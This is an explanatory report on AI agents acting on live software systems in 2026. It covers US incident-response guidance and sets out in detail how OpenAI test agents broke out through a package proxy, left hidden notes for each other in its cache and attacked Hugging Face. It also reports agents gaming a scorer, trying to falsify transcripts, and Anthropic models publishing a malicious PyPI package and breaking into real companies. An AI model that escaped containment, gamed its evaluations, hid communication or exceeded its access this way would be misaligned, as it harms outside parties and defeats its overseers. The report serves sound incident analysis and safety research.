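# AI agents acting on live software infrastructure: incidents, monitoring gaps, incident reporting and emergency stops

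## How agents reach live systems, and what counts as an unintended action

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it run commands, browse the web or call online services over many steps without a person approving each one. Programmers use agents to write and test software, companies use them to manage cloud servers, and researchers use them to look for security flaws. Much of this work involves computers that other people rely on. In 2025 and 2026, a number of agents acted on public software libraries, code-hosting sites, cloud platforms and government websites in ways that their operators (the people or companies running them) had not intended.

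Many of the known cases come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. (The laws that regulate these companies define them differently, by computing power, revenue or both.) TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece from late 2026, reports that between July and October 2026 the frontier developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases from training and testing, about half of which reached an outside party. The executive at the security company Mitiga who wrote the piece thinks the real number is above 80. Both figures are uncertain because organisations do not yet agree on what to count.

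### The parts of an agent

The language model inside an agent only produces text, so a second program, the harness, has to open files and contact websites for it. The harness sends the model a task and a description of the available tools. If the model's reply contains a tool call (text in an agreed format that names a tool and its inputs), the harness executes the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model for its next reply. A run is one agent's attempt at one task from start to finish, and a long run can take hundreds of these rounds.

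Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and it may not reflect everything that drives the action. The transcript is the record of the run, made up of the chain of thought, the tool calls and their results.

The agent's commands run in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep its actions away from other systems. The sandbox is usually a virtual machine or container on a larger computer, called the host. A completely isolated sandbox would be fairly safe but of little use for software work, which constantly draws on code from elsewhere, so operators open some network routes. Often they also give the agent credentials, which are passwords, tokens or keys that let their holder act on a system. The platform that receives a credential checks whether it is valid, but usually cannot tell whether a person, a script or an agent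 presented it.

*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports official US advice to assess the harness, the host and the network as well as the model, since each layer can block an agent or reveal odd behaviour.

### Installing one package

Suppose an agent has to draw a chart from a spreadsheet and needs a charting library. Such libraries are published on package registries, public services that host code for others to install, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. The agent's sandbox has no direct internet access and can reach only a package proxy, an internal server that fetches packages from the registry and stores copies.

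The model first writes a tool call containing an install command. Nothing has happened outside the conversation yet, and the harness is the earliest place to intervene. The operator can configure it to refuse certain commands or wait for a person's approval. The operator can also route the call through a monitor, a program or model that reads an agent's actions or reasoning and raises an alert or blocks an action. Only the operator can see the reasoning behind the call, except that the developer potentially can too if the model runs on the developer's servers.

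The harness then runs the command in the sandbox, and the command starts an installer. Whoever controls the host can see the new process and can freeze or delete the whole sandbox. The installer sends its request across the internal network, where a firewall drops any traffic not bound for the proxy. Network staff can log the request or cut the connection.

If the proxy already holds a copy of the package, it supplies that copy and the registry has no record of the request. Otherwise the proxy downloads the package from the registry and keeps a copy. The proxy's administrators see the package name, the version and the time, and they can block any package that isn't on an approved list. The registry's staff see a download from the proxy's address, which looks like any other company's download. They can remove a malicious package or suspend the account that published it, but they cannot stop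 the agent. The proxy is also the only machine in this chain connected to both the agent's network and the internet, so a flaw in it or an overly permissive rule can let the agent reach the rest of the internet.

When the file arrives, the installer unpacks it. Some packages run their own code during installation, with whatever permissions the sandbox allows. Software on the host may detect if that code does something it shouldn't. The harness then passes the model a line reporting success, and the agent draws its chart.

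Each of these interventions is a stop mechanism, meaning any technical way of halting an agent or removing its ability to act. Here, the means of stopping the agent are spread across several groups of people, none of whom sees the whole sequence, unlike the single button that the popular name "kill switch" suggests. Participants at a May 2026 workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made a similar point about agents with wider access. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, they warned that ordinary network and identity monitoring may miss unauthorised agent actions, and that isolating one host may not be enough when an agent can reach several connected services. A stop order, by contrast, is a government's legal instruction to a company to restrict, suspend or shut down an AI system. The company still needs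 a working stop mechanism to carry it out.

### Why publishing reaches strangers

Anyone can generally download packages from a public registry without an account, but publishing them requires an account and an upload credential. Registries such as PyPI and npm do not have a person review each package before release, so a new version is available to everyone almost at once.

Many machines install new package versions without anyone deciding to. Companies run build servers that reassemble their software whenever a programmer changes something, and a project's settings often request the newest compatible version of each package. Packages also depend on other packages, so installing one may bring in dozens that the user never chose. In March 2026 attackers put a backdoor into LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use to connect to language models. The compromised version stayed on PyPI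 for three hours, and Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports nearly 47,000 downloads in that time. The number of affected machines was probably lower, since one build server can download the same package many times a day. Even so, at the average rate, there would have been about 2,600 downloads before a maintainer who took ten minutes to notice the problem could respond.

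An agent with a publishing credential and access to the registry can reach the same systems as a human publisher. In *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026), a commentary for the news site CyberScoop, Mario Vuksan writes that nearly all of the year's agent incidents happened through the software supply chain, the outside code and services that programs depend on. "Nearly all" may be too strong, because the Mitiga executive's list of affected parties includes an Australian Medicare portal and US State Department forms.

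### The definition of a control incident

On 16 October 2026, NIST published voluntary guidance with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US civilian networks. The guidance's title uses "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "AI" because an executive order had told federal agencies to make that substitution in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The term does not imply that the systems exceed human intelligence.

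*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a control incident as one in which one or more agents take significant, "uninstructed" actions, meaning that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed them. The actions must also compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" that the operator imposed to set the scope of the task or maintain human oversight. The incident may occur in development, testing or ordinary use, and it counts whether or not it affects an outsider. A near miss falls short of a control incident but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. The agencies leave a severity scoring system to future work, so "significant" has no fixed threshold yet.

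US law already defined a cybersecurity incident, roughly as an event that endangers information or an information system without lawful authority, or that violates security rules. A control incident differs in that an AI system is the source of the event, rather than a system being its target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server, but the agencies also give examples that involve no hacking, such as an unauthorised payment or the unauthorised movement of a machine. In National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, lawyers reduce the question to whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

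The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but the agencies say it may also apply to companies that deploy them. CISA (2026) had already released separate guidance in May, with partner agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, for agents already in use in organisations.

### Injection, misuse and ordinary faults

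Prompt injection is hostile text that steers an agent. An attacker can type it directly to the model or hide it in a web page, email or document that the agent will later read. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026) describes both routes. The attack works because models receive the operator's instructions and the text of a web page as one stream, with no reliable way to distinguish commands from material to read. The agencies class an action as instructed if it results from prompt injection or from a backdoor that someone deliberately built into a model.

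Deliberate misuse falls outside the definition because a person told the agent to do the harmful thing. In an ordinary software fault, nobody asked for the harm, but no agent chose a course of action either. A backup script with a mistyped folder name deletes the wrong folder every time it runs, whereas an agent given the same task twice may take two different routes, which makes its failures harder to reproduce. Older schemes did not separate these cases. A 2021 white paper grouped "unauthorized decisions" with user error under unintentional failures, according to a summary in slides for NIST by In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies.

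An incident can count as a control incident rather than an ordinary fault even if human error contributed to it. The agencies' examples include an agent that exploits a misconfiguration someone left behind.

### Three invented cases

An agent comparing hotel prices opens a page containing hidden instructions to send the user's card details to another address, and it follows them. Under the definition, this is prompt injection and not a control incident, because an attacker directed it. If the agent then switched off its own logging, which the hidden instructions did not mention, that step would be uninstructed. If the page were instead an out-of-date manual whose author recommended, in good faith, deleting a folder that is now in use, there would be no adversary, and on a literal reading the deletion would also be uninstructed. The classification therefore depends on the intentions of the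 page's author, whom investigators may never identify.

In the next case, a company asks an agent to clear unused files from its cloud account, and the agent deletes a customer database that nobody had opened for a month. Its credential allowed the deletion, but the task may not have. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues, in different terms, that permission to use a tool is not authority for every use of it. If the company had written "leave databases alone", the agent broke an explicit policy and the definition fits. If it had written nothing, the answer depends on how the word "implicit" in the definition is read. Most operators would call customer data obviously off limits, but a sceptic could answer that the agent stayed within its task and did it badly, which would be an error of judgement rather than a breach of a limit. The definition includes no test of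 how obvious an unwritten limit must be. If the company had mistakenly put the database on its list of files to delete, the agent followed instructions and the error was human.

Suppose an agent has to summarise sales figures that sit behind a login, and it has no password. Without being told to, it tries common passwords until one works. If the login belongs to the operator, the agent has defeated one of the operator's own security measures. If the login belongs to another company, the agent has broken an unwritten limit on its task rather than a measure the operator imposed, and the other company has suffered a cybersecurity incident. If every guess had failed, "near miss" would be the natural label, although one could argue that the attempt alone broke an implicit policy. If the operator had hired the agent to test the strength of the login, the agent would have been following instructions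 when it made the same guesses.

### The view from the victim's side

The Mitiga executive objects to the exclusion of prompt injection and backdoored models because the event is an intrusion to the organisation that loses its data, whatever caused it. The organisation's logs would contain the same valid token and the same deletion in either case. The executive also notes that the guidance lists the model, harness, host and network as layers to monitor but omits identity, meaning the accounts and tokens a deployed agent uses to act on other people's systems.

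The security organisation OWASP also supports the objection in a report covered by Help Net Security. When an agent does damage unprompted, it uses the same permissions that an attacker would exploit through prompt injection, so limiting those permissions guards against both.

The argument for the distinction is that different causes may require different investigations even when the results look alike, as Eurasia Review notes. After a prompt injection, investigators look for the attacker and the hostile text. If the agent departed from its task without being attacked, they have to examine its instructions, its training and other runs of the same model, where the same thing may have happened. Although prompt injections are excluded from unintended actions, an injected agent that damages a system can still cause a cybersecurity incident under the older definition. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines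 AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is also considering a two-part revision of its general incident-response guide, with one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible second for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

The distinction is therefore reasonable for an operator to use when investigating its own agent, but it is a poor guide to who needs a warning. Applying it requires the transcript, which the operator has and the victim does not. A company that finds its database gone cannot tell whether the cause was a control incident or a prompt injection, and it needs to revoke the same credentials in either case.

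### Three ways to do harm

In the incidents of 2025 and 2026, agents came to affect live systems in three ways. In a breakout, the agent gets past the boundary meant to contain it, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the sandbox or in a server at its edge. OpenAI's agents did this before they attacked the AI-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026. In an open-connection case, the agent uses a route to the internet that someone left in place, by mistake or on purpose. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* contrasts the OpenAI case with one that same month at the UK's AI Security Institute, where an agent under test used internet access that its testers had given it. An agent can also do damage with access that its operator granted for the job, as when Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database in 2025.

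These differences affect the chance of noticing an unintended action in time. A breakout involves at least one action that the boundary should have prevented, which a monitor can look for. Traffic over an open connection breaks no network rule, so someone has to examine what the agent is sending and to whom. An agent that misuses granted access may leave only a valid login and a permitted command in the platform's records, so a person or monitor needs information about the task to recognise the problem.

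## Agents that broke out of a test environment: OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, about 700 of the agents in the test joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. Although nobody at OpenAI had told them to, they reached the internet through OpenAI's package proxy and broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

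Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One, a technical report by OpenAI, has a timeline that begins in April. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), deals mainly with the week of the attack and what the agents wrote to one another. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

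### The test and its package proxy

The test, ExploitGym, is a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each one, the agent gets a program with a specified security flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. Under the instructions, agents could use only the specified flaw, and any other route would count as a failure. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that block hacking requests in its products, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do.

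Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

The sandboxes had no direct internet access. Agents could install software only through the package proxy, which was OpenAI's own installation of JFrog's Artifactory. Many agents shared this installation and logged in with the same credential. The proxy did not separate its users' activity, so an agent could see which packages other agents had requested.

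### Notes in the proxy

The first signs appeared in training runs where agents had ordinary office and research tasks. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet whose instructions pointed to files on Google Drive. It had no internet access, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. The agent kept looking for a way around this and tried to attack the proxy with a server-side request forgery, which gets a server to fetch addresses it should refuse. The attempt failed but left a file behind.

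Four days later, another agent was missing a protein database file and reasoned that some other agent might have a copy. It left a note in the proxy: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From 13 May, other agents probing the proxy found notes like this and added their own. They didn't need to exploit a security flaw to leave notes, because the shared credential let them write files as well as install packages.

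On 26 May agents got a request forgery to work and reached the internet through the proxy, partly by using information from the message board. That same day, agents in an unrelated run, which had limited web access through a separate service, found six Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online. They used these to create a repository on the site and set up a small program there to relay their traffic. OpenAI has no evidence linking this run to the July attack, which happened more than six weeks later.

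On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym exploited a flaw in how the proxy renewed login tokens to turn the shared, low-privilege credential into an administrator's. They then created their own administrator accounts and installed add-ons that let them run commands on the proxy itself. Their traffic grew so heavy that the proxy went down late on 4 July.

OpenAI's staff found the unauthorised account and took the proxy offline, a week after they had received an alert about the same activity. By early on 6 July they had a rebuilt version running. It no longer gave new workloads the shared credential, and it blocked the routes the agents had used to gain administrator rights. Switching to the rebuilt version also erased the old messages. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July.

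### Back on the internet

Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt proxy failed on 6 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the new version came online, an agent loaded a public bug-tracking page. OpenAI had closed the weaknesses it knew about, but the agents found others. Willison (2026) points out that JFrog's release notes for a later version credit OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities. JFrog's software is commercial, so other organisations that ran it may have had some of the same flaws.

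The agents recreated the message board the same day, this time by writing messages into the names of folders in the proxy's cache, which required no more permission than installing a package. The rebuild had wiped the earlier messages but not what the model had learned, and OpenAI notes that the internal model had been trained while the earlier board and the internet route existed.

The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible. The flaw it was supposed to use could not reveal the flag, because the program threw away the output that the flaw affected. The agent posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, according to Wijk and colleagues, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files.

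On 9 July two agents separately took full control of the virtual machines that contained their sandboxes. One then tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through the proxy. Other agents took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to anyone online. This gave them a computer outside OpenAI where they could run any code, and they used it as a base for the attack that followed.

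### Inside Hugging Face

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next morning the same agent uploaded a malicious dataset to the site. When Hugging Face's servers processed it, they returned some internal data, including credentials for the production systems. Within hours, hundreds of agents had stopped work on other projects to join in.

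At 16:07 UTC that day, an agent ran its first command on a Hugging Face worker, one of the machines that process datasets for the website. The agents also installed a small control program on the workers that checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds. They then moved from the workers to the clusters, which are groups of machines that the company manages as single systems. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one worker to having administrative access across several clusters.

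Over the next day and a half, the agents gathered credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging. They also changed one private code repository and opened a draft request to merge the change, which set off an automated build. The request closed without a merge, and nothing from it reached a release.

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, but most of the leading participants had already stopped. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why.

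The company's own reconstruction, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. It draws on logs from the hijacked Modal application as well as Hugging Face's records.

### The extent of the damage

According to OpenAI's final count, agents ran code on 41 production workers, gained full control of at least one underlying machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took rows from private datasets and a 731 MB file of benchmark data from a user's account.

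Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible and before it had finished assessing the effect on customer data. The disclosure reports no evidence of tampering with the company's public models, datasets or hosted applications, and checks of its container images and published packages found nothing wrong. For anyone outside the company, those checks matter more than the number of workers, because altered packages would have spread to other people's machines. OpenAI reports no effect on its products or its customers' data.

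The agents could have done more harm. One held a key that could restart or delete running Hugging Face machines. It wrote that doing so was outside its task and posed serious ethical risks, and it left the machines alone, though it kept using other stolen credentials. The agents were mostly searching for information, which may explain why they destroyed little despite copying a lot.

The agents also used an application and an account belonging to people who had no part in the test. The application ran on Modal, whose technology chief, Akshat Bubna, says in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the agents did not compromise Modal's platform and that its customer had left the application exposed. At another service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, the agents took over a user's account with a credential they found in an archive of public text posts. They stored attack code and stolen credentials there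 from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI found no evidence of effects on the service beyond that account.

Agents also targeted OpenAI's own systems. From 9 July, they planted a substitute for a trusted software image in the proxy's cache, so that a test machine requesting the original would run their version. OpenAI confirmed that the swap worked but found no sign that any machine had loaded the substitute.

### Why the agents went outside their tasks

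OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that required several conditions at once. Some of the tasks were impossible, the models kept working on them for a long time, and messages from other agents drew the models away from their assignments.

The clearest evidence concerns impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been answered correctly by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. Relative to their numbers, the unsolved tasks came up about 47 times as often as the others.

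ExploitGym's creators think even more of the tasks are broken. They estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw, according to Wijk and colleagues. If the estimate is right, agents must have found the flag another way in many of the tasks that OpenAI counts as solved. That is plausible, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent obtained the flag.

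Working time also seems to have mattered. OpenAI gave some agents a much larger reasoning budget than its products allow, and agents that reasoned more were more likely to probe their sandboxes and join the board. But hard tasks also take agents longer, so it's difficult to tell how much of the effect comes from the time itself.

Neither condition explains why the agents turned to a package proxy when they got stuck. OpenAI points to reinforcement learning as the reason. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to a high score. If the score depends only on the result, a shortcut scores as high as an honest solution. Researchers call taking such shortcuts reward hacking.

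OpenAI found examples of the models involved being rewarded during training for getting around restrictions. One agent had to recreate a software library that it was allowed to query but not read. It exploited a weakness in the set-up, copied the hidden library into its answer and received a positive reward. Another had to publish a post on a mock social media site with a particular update time, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time from there and was also rewarded.

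OpenAI reviewed the models' chains of thought and found that this kind of probing had increased during one of the training runs behind the internal model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the habit spread from exercises in which agents had an official tool for working together and did better when they used it.

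These trends show that the behaviour grew while training was rewarding it. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because training changes many things about a model at once. A better test would compare the model with one trained on the same tasks without the faulty rewards.

Instructions probably played a part too. After the incident, OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the harness and standing instructions from its coding product, which encourage a model to stay within bounds. It found that attacks on infrastructure outside the task could fall by more than 99%. These preliminary results suggest that the same models behave very differently with clearer limits.

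### What the agents wrote to one another

OpenAI had meant to isolate all of these agents from each other. It launched tens of thousands of them from 7 July, and Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 that used the main message board by 13 July. Together they posted over 70,000 messages and files.

Much of this traffic concerned ways to cheat. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which gave them the right answer to any task. They didn't submit the flags because they had concluded from the published ExploitGym paper that the scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags.

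Instead, hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to get past the check they expected. Some built easier versions of the target programs and tried to swap them in, while others tried to find ways to alter the record of their actions or interfere with the scoring. This work led to the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs that might show how the scorer worked.

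The agents divided up the work. One agent with a large budget coordinated several projects and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Others volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, because the result might help the rest. Agents pressured those near the end of their budgets to volunteer.

Many agents recognised in their chain of thought that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One acknowledged this, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it, though some may have done so only briefly.

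One exception was an agent that judged another's uploads to be malicious and stayed out of the attack. Another agent asked the board whether it should use the hijacked Modal application to email the owner of a private dataset and ask for access. It dropped the idea after a third agent objected that this was social engineering. Three to six agents considered telling a human what was going on, but none did.

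OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate, so some agents may have treated messages on the board as legitimate instructions. That would still fit the US agencies' definition of a control incident, because the messages came from neither the operator nor an attacker.

### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI explains the attack by saying that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Wijk and colleagues think that learning about the scorer was a stronger motive. They examined 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and found that 97 had expressed an interest in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or records of earlier attempts, so most had both aims. The main motive appeared to be understanding the scorer for about 60 of the agents and finding solutions or records for about 30.

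An AI model made these classifications, and the investigators had no time to check them in detail, so the evidence better supports a mixture of motives than a precise ranking. The differences between motives still matter for test design. Removing answers from the internet would help against agents looking for solutions, but these agents already had correct flags and attacked Hugging Face anyway.

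The accounts also conflict over whether the agents managed to falsify records. According to OpenAI, none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which an agent had made a tool call appear to be something else or return a false result. These cases were small tests and easy to spot. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and neither account resolves the contradiction. The independent finding deserves more weight here because it is more specific and the investigators saw the altered transcripts themselves.

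OpenAI supplied the data for both accounts, so they are not fully independent. Hugging Face's logs are separate evidence of the break-in, but they contain little about why the agents broke in.

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues had several gaps. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, under terms that allowed the company to redact non-public information. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and most were missing a small part of the agent's activity. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, but it was one of the two models in the attack and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. They caught some of its mistakes, expect that they missed others, and could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

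They had no access to the internal model, so they could not rerun it under different conditions to see what would have stopped it. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. No outside party has checked OpenAI's account on those questions.

### Signs of a wider pattern

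OpenAI's description of the incident as rare is reasonable if it refers to scale. The attack involved about 700 agents, during a test that had many impossible tasks and let some agents run for days. The individual behaviours involved were more common. In May, an agent with a spreadsheet to complete tried to attack the proxy, and another agent posted the first message there because it was missing a protein file. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least that month. Nolan (2026) reports that another group of OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, which the company confirmed only after Reuters reported it.

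Within a week of the attack on Hugging Face, agents were again taking over parts of OpenAI's own network. On 19 July one group used a publicly known flaw in the Linux operating system to get from a container on the proxy to the machine running it. Agents also read 956 stored secrets that day, including passwords and keys for OpenAI's internal systems, before staff began to halt the test.

In a separate run on the same day, a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the proxy's cache, and used them to create a new administrator credential for itself. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this model as being in the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next major release. Its later training differed from Astra's, and it was not one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face. Removing those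 two models would not have been enough to prevent further access, because another model could use what they had left behind.

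## Test agents left connected to the internet: PyPI, GitHub and public websites

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had to get through a package proxy to reach the internet. In several other tests during 2026, agents already had internet access, either because of a setup mistake or because the testers had chosen to allow it. Agents in these tests broke into companies, published malicious software and tried to deceive strangers while working on their assigned exercises.

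OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own past tests, where it found its cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, and Anthropic added a fourth in September. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, where an agent has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. An outside partner, Irregular, had built all the environments.

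The prompts falsely told the models that they had no internet access. A misconfiguration, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding with Irregular, had left machines in the exercises connected, and neither company had noticed. The prompts also put no limit on where the models could look for the flag. Anthropic ran the models without the filters that block hacking requests in its products, though the models had gone through their usual safety training. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular was still conducting its own investigation in July.

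### The package on PyPI

In the case that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5's task was to hack a fictional company. About 30 actions into a run of nearly 1,900, it used credentials found in the exercise to reach the real internet. It also found a set-up guide with instructions for the company's developers to install a Python package that didn't exist on PyPI. The model reasoned that if it published a package under that name, the company's machines would install it and run its code. Anthropic thinks this may have been the intended solution, although nobody meant the model to use the real PyPI.

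The model spent most of the run trying to open a PyPI account. It needed an email address, which required a phone number. When it couldn't find a free number, it looked for money to buy one, trying credentials for payment processors and searching for cryptocurrency. That failed too. It eventually found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked and published the package more than 1,300 actions after settling on the plan.

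Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic now believes all of them belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. One vendor's scanner exposed its credentials in the process, and the model used them to get into the vendor's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The session timed out while the model was preparing another package.

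The damage stayed small largely because no real software depended on the name the model had registered. The LiteLLM backdoor spread much further because many agent frameworks already used that package.

Early on, at action 81, the model wrote that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action it reasoned that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack and not okay, but then decided that it was probably in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the organisations that had issued the websites' security certificates. It also took the date, 2026, as proof that someone had staged the environment. A model's training data stops some time before people use the model, so the current date can look like the future.

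### Three other incidents from the same partner

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four separate runs because the fictional company in the exercise had a nearly identical name. In the run that Anthropic examined most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against its intended target without finding the flag. It then searched for anything else the company owned and found the real company's web application. It downloaded users' email addresses, read their chat histories and deleted an account. Over the four runs, the model also took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.

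Partway through an exercise, an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5 lost its target machine, which the exercise shut down after 24 hours. While looking for the machine, the model reached the public internet. It tested at length whether this internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed replica. It then scanned about 9,000 targets, assumed nearby machines were meant for other contestants, and broke into one that belonged to an unrelated company. It downloaded files from that machine and installed a script for controlling it remotely. The model stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

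The fourth incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model made its own target unreachable by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It realised that the task was now impossible and tried to end it with the command meant for that, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the harness. The model tried to give up seven more times. It also found a route to the internet, got into an outsider's machine and used a password stored there to gain administrator access. It collected more credentials and read one person's private information before its budget ran out.

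In three of these four incidents, the agent turned to outside systems after its intended target had disappeared or its attempts on that target had failed. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had also been given impossible tasks. However, Anthropic's agents worked alone, and Anthropic found no attempts to conceal what they had done.

### The dispute over what the models believed

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Anthropic based this judgement mainly on the false statement in the prompt. Such exercises often contain realistic details, so a model that trusts the prompt could reasonably mistake a real company for part of the exercise. Anthropic also found it encouraging that its most recent model had stopped when it realised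 its target was real.

By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and acknowledged that what the models wrote was not enough to support such strong claims about what they believed. It now saw biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm.

Separate instances of Mythos 5 saw the tool results from the PyPI run one at a time, without the rest of the transcript, and judged 79% of them to be likely signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model clearly interpreted the evidence that way only three times, or for about 1% of its actions. It usually described the results as part of the simulation and otherwise ignored the question of whether the system was real. The model could evidently recognise a real system, but it rarely did so once it was carrying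 out a plan.

Researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to the PyPI plan, it said they might in up to 88% of its answers. By action 250 this had fallen to about 15%, and it was near zero when the package went online, even though the model had seen much more evidence by then that the internet was real. Its answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when the researchers called the question a private note, and 13% of the time otherwise.

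Anthropic then used tools that put a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, one tool's description indicated that the environment was real. These descriptions can be wrong, and Anthropic treats them as weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not write down.

### Rerunning the transcripts with edited evidence

Resampling tests the role of belief more directly. Researchers cut the transcript at a chosen point, change something the model has just seen, and let the model continue from there many times. If the model attacks because it thinks the target is fake, evidence that the target is real should make it stop more often.

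For the PyPI case, Anthropic chose one point where Mythos 5 was still exploring the network (action 58) and another where it was about to commit to its plan (action 67). The researchers changed the output before each point to make the internet look more real or more fake, for instance by adding information about security certificates. They then let Mythos 5 continue for five turns, while another Claude model simulated the results of its tool calls.

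At action 67, the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88% when it saw evidence of a real system. But it acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of reruns whichever evidence it saw. At action 58, it did so in 74% to 89% of reruns, and again the evidence made no significant difference. In one rerun, the model wrote, "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless".

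When the researchers inserted a line saying that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it. A recent reminder to stay within the exercise also worked. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three turns had passed.

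These results are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's July explanation, at least for Mythos 5. If the model had attacked because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, doubts about that belief should have slowed it down. The results best fit a model that would risk serious harm to others as long as it could find some reason to call the target fake. They don't show that the model knew its targets were real and lied about it, because it mostly stopped when the evidence was conclusive.

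The method may have made further misbehaviour more likely, because the model was continuing a transcript that already contained some of its own earlier choices. The invented tool results were also imperfect. Anthropic used AI models to classify the outcomes and could not check them all by hand. It is more confident in the differences between conditions than in any single rate.

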